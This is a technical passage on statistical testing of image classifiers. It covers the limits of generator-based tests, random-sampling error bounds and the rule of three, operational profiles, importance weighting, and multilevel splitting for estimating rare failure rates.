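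Sensor noise and other damage to an image are easier to miss than absent objects. A generator trained on MNIST learns to draw digits on a black background. DLFuzz's digits had faint noise in the background, and people confirmed 98 of its 100 failures. A latent search would be unlikely to find the same images. A noisy camera could plausibly produce similar ones, though it is much less likely to produce the exact pattern of noise that DLFuzz computes. A generator trained on clean photographs is also unlikely to produce the severely altered contrast that one CIFAR-10 network, described earlier, handled badly.

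DeepJanus's house numbers lie even farther from the training data, because the tool draws them as black-and-white outlines that look nothing like photographs. People could still read 46 of them, so some valid images lie well outside what a model learns from SVHN. Few of those 46 were real failures, since only about 4 still showed a 5.

### Blind spots shared with the classifier

Testers usually train the generator on the same images as the classifier, as Maryam and colleagues did to keep their comparison fair. The tests can then miss failures on kinds of images that the training set lacks. If the set contains no snow-covered traffic signs, for example, neither model has learned to recognize or generate them, so the classifier may fail on most snowy signs and still pass every test. A validator trained on the same set would make this worse, because it would probably reject a snowy sign from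 another source.

A generator can expose other faults in the same data. In the experiment by Speth and colleagues in which signs with bright borders had wrong labels, the generator could still reproduce bright borders because its training pictures included plenty of them. Latent testing is therefore much better suited to finding what the classifier learned wrongly than what the training set left out.

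One remedy is to use a generator trained on other data. Maryam and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, which was already trained on a separate and much larger collection, and adapted it to each task. On CIFAR-10, it did better than a VAE and a GAN trained only on CIFAR-10. The outside data may have helped, but Stable Diffusion is also a different and far more complex model, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Adapting it to the classifier's training set may also remove some of the variety that made it attractive.

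A text prompt offers more direct control. A tester who suspects that snow causes errors can ask for a snowy sign instead of waiting for one to appear by chance. Maryam and colleagues' prompts described only the type of image and its class, so their results do not show how well this works for unusual conditions. Somebody still has to check the pictures, because they may not match their labels, as happened with the teddy bears. Testers also won't think to prompt for conditions that they don't suspect cause errors.

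For noise and other damage, the tester can combine methods. Riccio and Tonella suggest generating new images, filtering out the invalid ones and using the rest as seeds for small pixel changes. The generator provides new handwriting styles, and the pixel changes add variations that the generator does not produce. This should cover more than either method alone, but current validators are too unreliable to filter the images without human help.

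Newly collected photographs do not depend on what any generator has learned. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets from the same kinds of source as the originals, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Photographs taken in the conditions where the system will be used are a stricter check, and they can reveal conditions that the generator leaves out. However, they take time to collect and label, and they will probably also miss a condition that occurs once in a million pictures.

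## What can random sampling still measure?

Photographs collected where a classifier will work can also show how often it will fail there. The tester draws n images at random from those the system will meet, asks people to label them and counts the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers estimates θ, the failure rate in use. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would average exactly θ over many repetitions of the test. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and θ, is the square root of the variance that Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) give in *Operation is the hardest teacher*:

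√(θ(1 − θ)/n).

If a network misclassifies 2% of images and the tester draws 10,000 at random, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests will give an estimate between 1.7% and 2.3%. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so for the same failure rate, 10,000 photographs with 150,528 values each give the same precision as 10,000 images of digits with 784 values each.

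Estimating the failure rate θ to a given relative precision takes more tests when failures are rare. With n tests, the relative error is about 1/√(nθ), where nθ is the expected number of failures. An estimate accurate to about 10% therefore needs about 100 failures, or 100/θ tests. If θ is 1 in 100,000, that is 10 million tests. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call that many tests prohibitive for a single image classifier.

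### When no test fails

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, but this doesn't show that the classifier never fails. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the usual remedy, the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, 3/n is approximately an upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate.

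The rule follows from the chance that all n tests pass, (1 − θ)^n, where θ is the true failure rate. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for θ gives about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for complications that none of their patients had yet suffered. They advise using it for n above 30. At n = 30 it gives 10%, close to the exact bound of 9.5%. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

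A tester needs 3 million tests with no failures to show in this way that a classifier fails less than once in a million images. If a person takes six seconds to label each image, the labelling alone takes 5,000 hours.

### Does the test set match use?

A held-out test set is a random test in this sense if its images are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on, but often they are not. Suppose a digit reader fails on 0.5% of digits written by bank clerks and 4% of those written by children. If children write a tenth of the digits it is used on, its overall failure rate is 0.85%. A test set with equal numbers from each group would give 2.25%, and adding more images in the same proportions would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

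In software engineering, the operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a public dataset is only a proxy for use until someone shows how the two are related. In the paper's example, a language model scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix of the two tasks.

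The formulas also assume independent tests. A camera that films one road sign for two minutes at 25 frames a second produces 3,000 images, but if the classifier classifies the first correctly, it will probably get the rest right too. Those frames provide far too little evidence for a bound of 0.1% for road signs in general.

### Why the yield of a search is not a failure rate

A guided search looks for failures, so the share of its tests that fail depends on the search as well as the classifier. Guerriero and colleagues compared random testing with DeepEST, a tool that picks test images from a large unlabelled collection and favours those the classifier seems likely to get wrong. One of their digit networks misread 95 of 10,000 images, a rate of 0.95%. In 200 random tests, they found 1.9 failures on average. In 200 tests chosen by DeepEST using the classifier's confidence, they found an average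 of 44.6, a rate of 22%.

The tester can recover the true rate if the probability of selecting each image is known. Let p(x) be the probability of image x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one, and the estimate is

(1/n) Σ p(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the tests that fail.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 equally likely images. The classifier is unsure about 1,000 of them and gets 91 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 9 wrong, so the true failure rate is 1%. If the tester takes 90% of the tests from the unsure group, 8.2% of the tests fail.

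The test now samples low-confidence images nine times as often as they appear in use, so each failure among them counts as 1/9. It samples high-confidence images a ninth as often as they appear in use, so each failure among them counts as 9. The expected estimate is 0.0819 × 1/9 + 0.0001 × 9 = 0.01, which is the correct failure rate.

With 1,000 tests, this design yields about 82 failures instead of 10, but its standard error is 0.30 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.31 of plain random sampling. Nearly all the error comes from the confident mistakes. Most runs contain none of them and give an estimate of about 0.9%. Roughly one run in ten contains at least one, and each such mistake adds 0.9 points to the estimate.

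Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) ran into this problem in *DeepSample*, which compares eight ways of choosing test images on eleven networks. One method first chose a group of images that the network had classified with similar confidence, then chose an image from that group. Its estimates jumped whenever it selected an image that the network had misclassified with high confidence, and in three cases its typical error was larger with 800 tests than with 50. Two simpler weighting methods were more stable and found about 70 failures in 200 tests on digit images, compared with 15 for plain random sampling. Plain random sampling gave the most stable estimates as the number of tests grew, because it does not depend on a guess about where the failures are.

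Weighting cannot correct most of the latent searches described earlier, because the probability that a hill climb ends at a particular image depends on every path that leads there, and nobody can add up all those paths. Weighting also requires a test distribution that can produce every failure that can occur in use, a condition set out in *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025). Speth and colleagues drew 16 latent coordinates between −1 and 1. Only 0.2% of draws from a standard normal prior have all 16 coordinates in that range, so no weights could turn their results into a failure rate for the whole prior.

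A large number of pixels can also make the weights useless. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how often a classifier fails on a digit with Gaussian noise, and makes the noise 10% stronger on all 784 pixels to provoke more failures. Each weight is a product of 784 ratios, one per pixel, so the weights vary enormously. By the standard formula for effective sample size, a million weighted tests are then equivalent to about six unweighted ones. Shifting the noise only in the direction of the decision boundary would avoid this, but the tester would have to know that direction.

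### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) rejected importance weighting for this reason in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They adapted multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris had described in 1951 for estimating particle transmission. The method breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones.

The method needs a number that shows how close an image is to failing. Webb and colleagues used the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the correct class. The image fails when this margin reaches zero. The procedure has five steps:

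1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the seed image and calculate the margin of each.
2. Set a level that the best tenth of the copies reach. The probability of reaching it is about 0.1.
3. Discard the rest and duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level.
5. Set a new level that a tenth of these copies reach, and repeat until the level is zero.

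The steps in stage 4 follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which also rejects some moves towards unlikely noise. After enough steps, the copies have the same distribution as ordinary noise draws that score above the level. A hill climb keeps any change that improves the score, without accounting for how improbable the result is.

The earlier example, a digit 1.5 from a flat boundary with noise of σ = 0.3, shows how the product builds up. Its failure rate is about 3 in 10 million.

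| Level | Distance moved towards the boundary | Share of copies that get there from the previous level | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 10% | 10^-1 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 10% | 10^-2 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 10% | 10^-3 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 10% | 10^-4 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 10% | 10^-5 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 10% | 10^-6 |
| 7 | 1.50 (failure) | 28.7% | 2.87 × 10^-7 |

With 1,000 random steps per copy between levels, this takes about 60 million runs of the classifier. The relative error is about 7.5% if the copies behave as independent draws. Plain sampling would need about 620 million runs for the same precision. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 10^-14, splitting would need a little over twice as many runs, while plain sampling would need nearly 10^16.

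Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had written 500 rules for it, and exact verification had shown that the network could break 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per rule. Plain sampling took about three minutes and 10 billion draws per rule, and missed the eight rarest violations. Both methods correctly gave zero for the other 328 rules, though a zero from sampling doesn't prove that the network can't break a rule.

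On networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. The number of pixels had some effect, because copies take longer to spread out in a larger space. On MNIST, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy, but CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many values, required more steps for comparable accuracy.

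The method can also show whether robustness to one size of change carries over to another. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network while it trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures under random changes of up to 0.2 became rarer, but failures under random changes of up to 0.3 started to become more common after about 20 rounds of training.

All these image results concern random noise around a single seed, so they do not cover other styles of handwriting. As Webb and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can still look for the one failure that random noise would never hit.

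### Newer estimators

Later researchers have mostly kept this definition of a failure rate and changed how they estimate or use it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) bases a training method on the definition. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, describes an efficient estimator that uses gradients to choose better steps, as Webb and colleagues had suggested. In engineering, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling and warns that too few samples at each level can make a splitting estimate very inaccurate.

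Wang and colleagues replaced the margin with a distance in a learned representation. Their tool, SCARCE, trains a network to place failing and passing images in separate regions, then sets the levels by how close images are to the failing region. Testing a million noisy copies of each of 100 MNIST seeds gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. SCARCE's estimates were between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a traditional version of splitting gave 0.96%, or 2.4 times the true rate.

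Wang and colleagues attribute the traditional method's error to a badly set threshold, so the error is not evidence against splitting in general. A failure rate of 0.4% is also common enough for plain sampling to estimate it to within about 10% from 25,000 copies, so the experiment does not show how SCARCE performs on rarer failures, where it would be most useful. SCARCE needs labelled failures to learn from, and could miss a kind of failure that looks nothing like them.

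### Estimating reliability from an operational profile

Noise around one seed covers a tiny part of what a classifier meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to combine many such local estimates in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the inputs into small cells and calculate

θ = Σ Op_i λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λ_i is the failure rate inside that cell. To estimate Op_i, they place a small bump of probability on each collected data point and add the bumps together.

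Each cell must be small enough to contain only one correct label. A cell takes the label of any labelled image it contains, or the classifier's most common answer if it has none. A cell with conflicting labels gets a failure rate of 1.

This worked on a toy problem with two input numbers and 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. With 784 pixels, even two intervals per pixel would give about 10^236 cells. For images, Zhao and colleagues instead trained VAEs and divided their latent spaces, which had 8 coordinates for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They still could not evaluate every cell, so they took the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. In each cell they sampled images and used the splitting method of Webb and colleagues to estimate the failure rate under small pixel changes.

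| Images | Error on the test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The profile made a large difference for digits, where the most common cells failed much less often than the others. The weighted estimates exceed the test errors because they include altered versions of each image, and they depend on how much alteration the tester allows. Zhao and colleagues published no variance for the image estimates, so these figures have no confidence bounds.

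The estimates also rest on strong assumptions. The collected images must be representative of those the classifier will receive in use, but developers often balance the classes in a training set. Inputs must be spread evenly within each cell, which is doubtful if real variation comes from lighting or camera angle. The classifier must also do better than chance in every cell. If it misreads everything in an empty cell as the same wrong digit, the method treats that digit as the correct label and records no failures. The paper acknowledges this danger and suggests that people label such regions.

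The latent space helps with estimating the profile, but Zhao and colleagues note that robustness is a property of pixel space, so compressing the images does not reduce the number of cells that a full evaluation would have to cover. Leaving cells out also limits how low the estimated failure rate can go. If the evaluated cells account for 99% of use and the tester cautiously assumes that the classifier always fails in the rest, the estimate cannot fall below 1%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% after 300 tests without a failure on images drawn from use.

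Evidence gathered before deployment can supplement such tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) starts from an assessor's prior beliefs about a two-class classifier and updates them with its results in operation. In one example, the goal is 90% confidence that accuracy exceeds 99.9%, which would take about 2,300 tests with no errors if there were no prior evidence. The model assumes that each input is an independent draw from a stable operational profile. Summer tests of a sign reader don't meet that condition for winter use, even if it passed them all.
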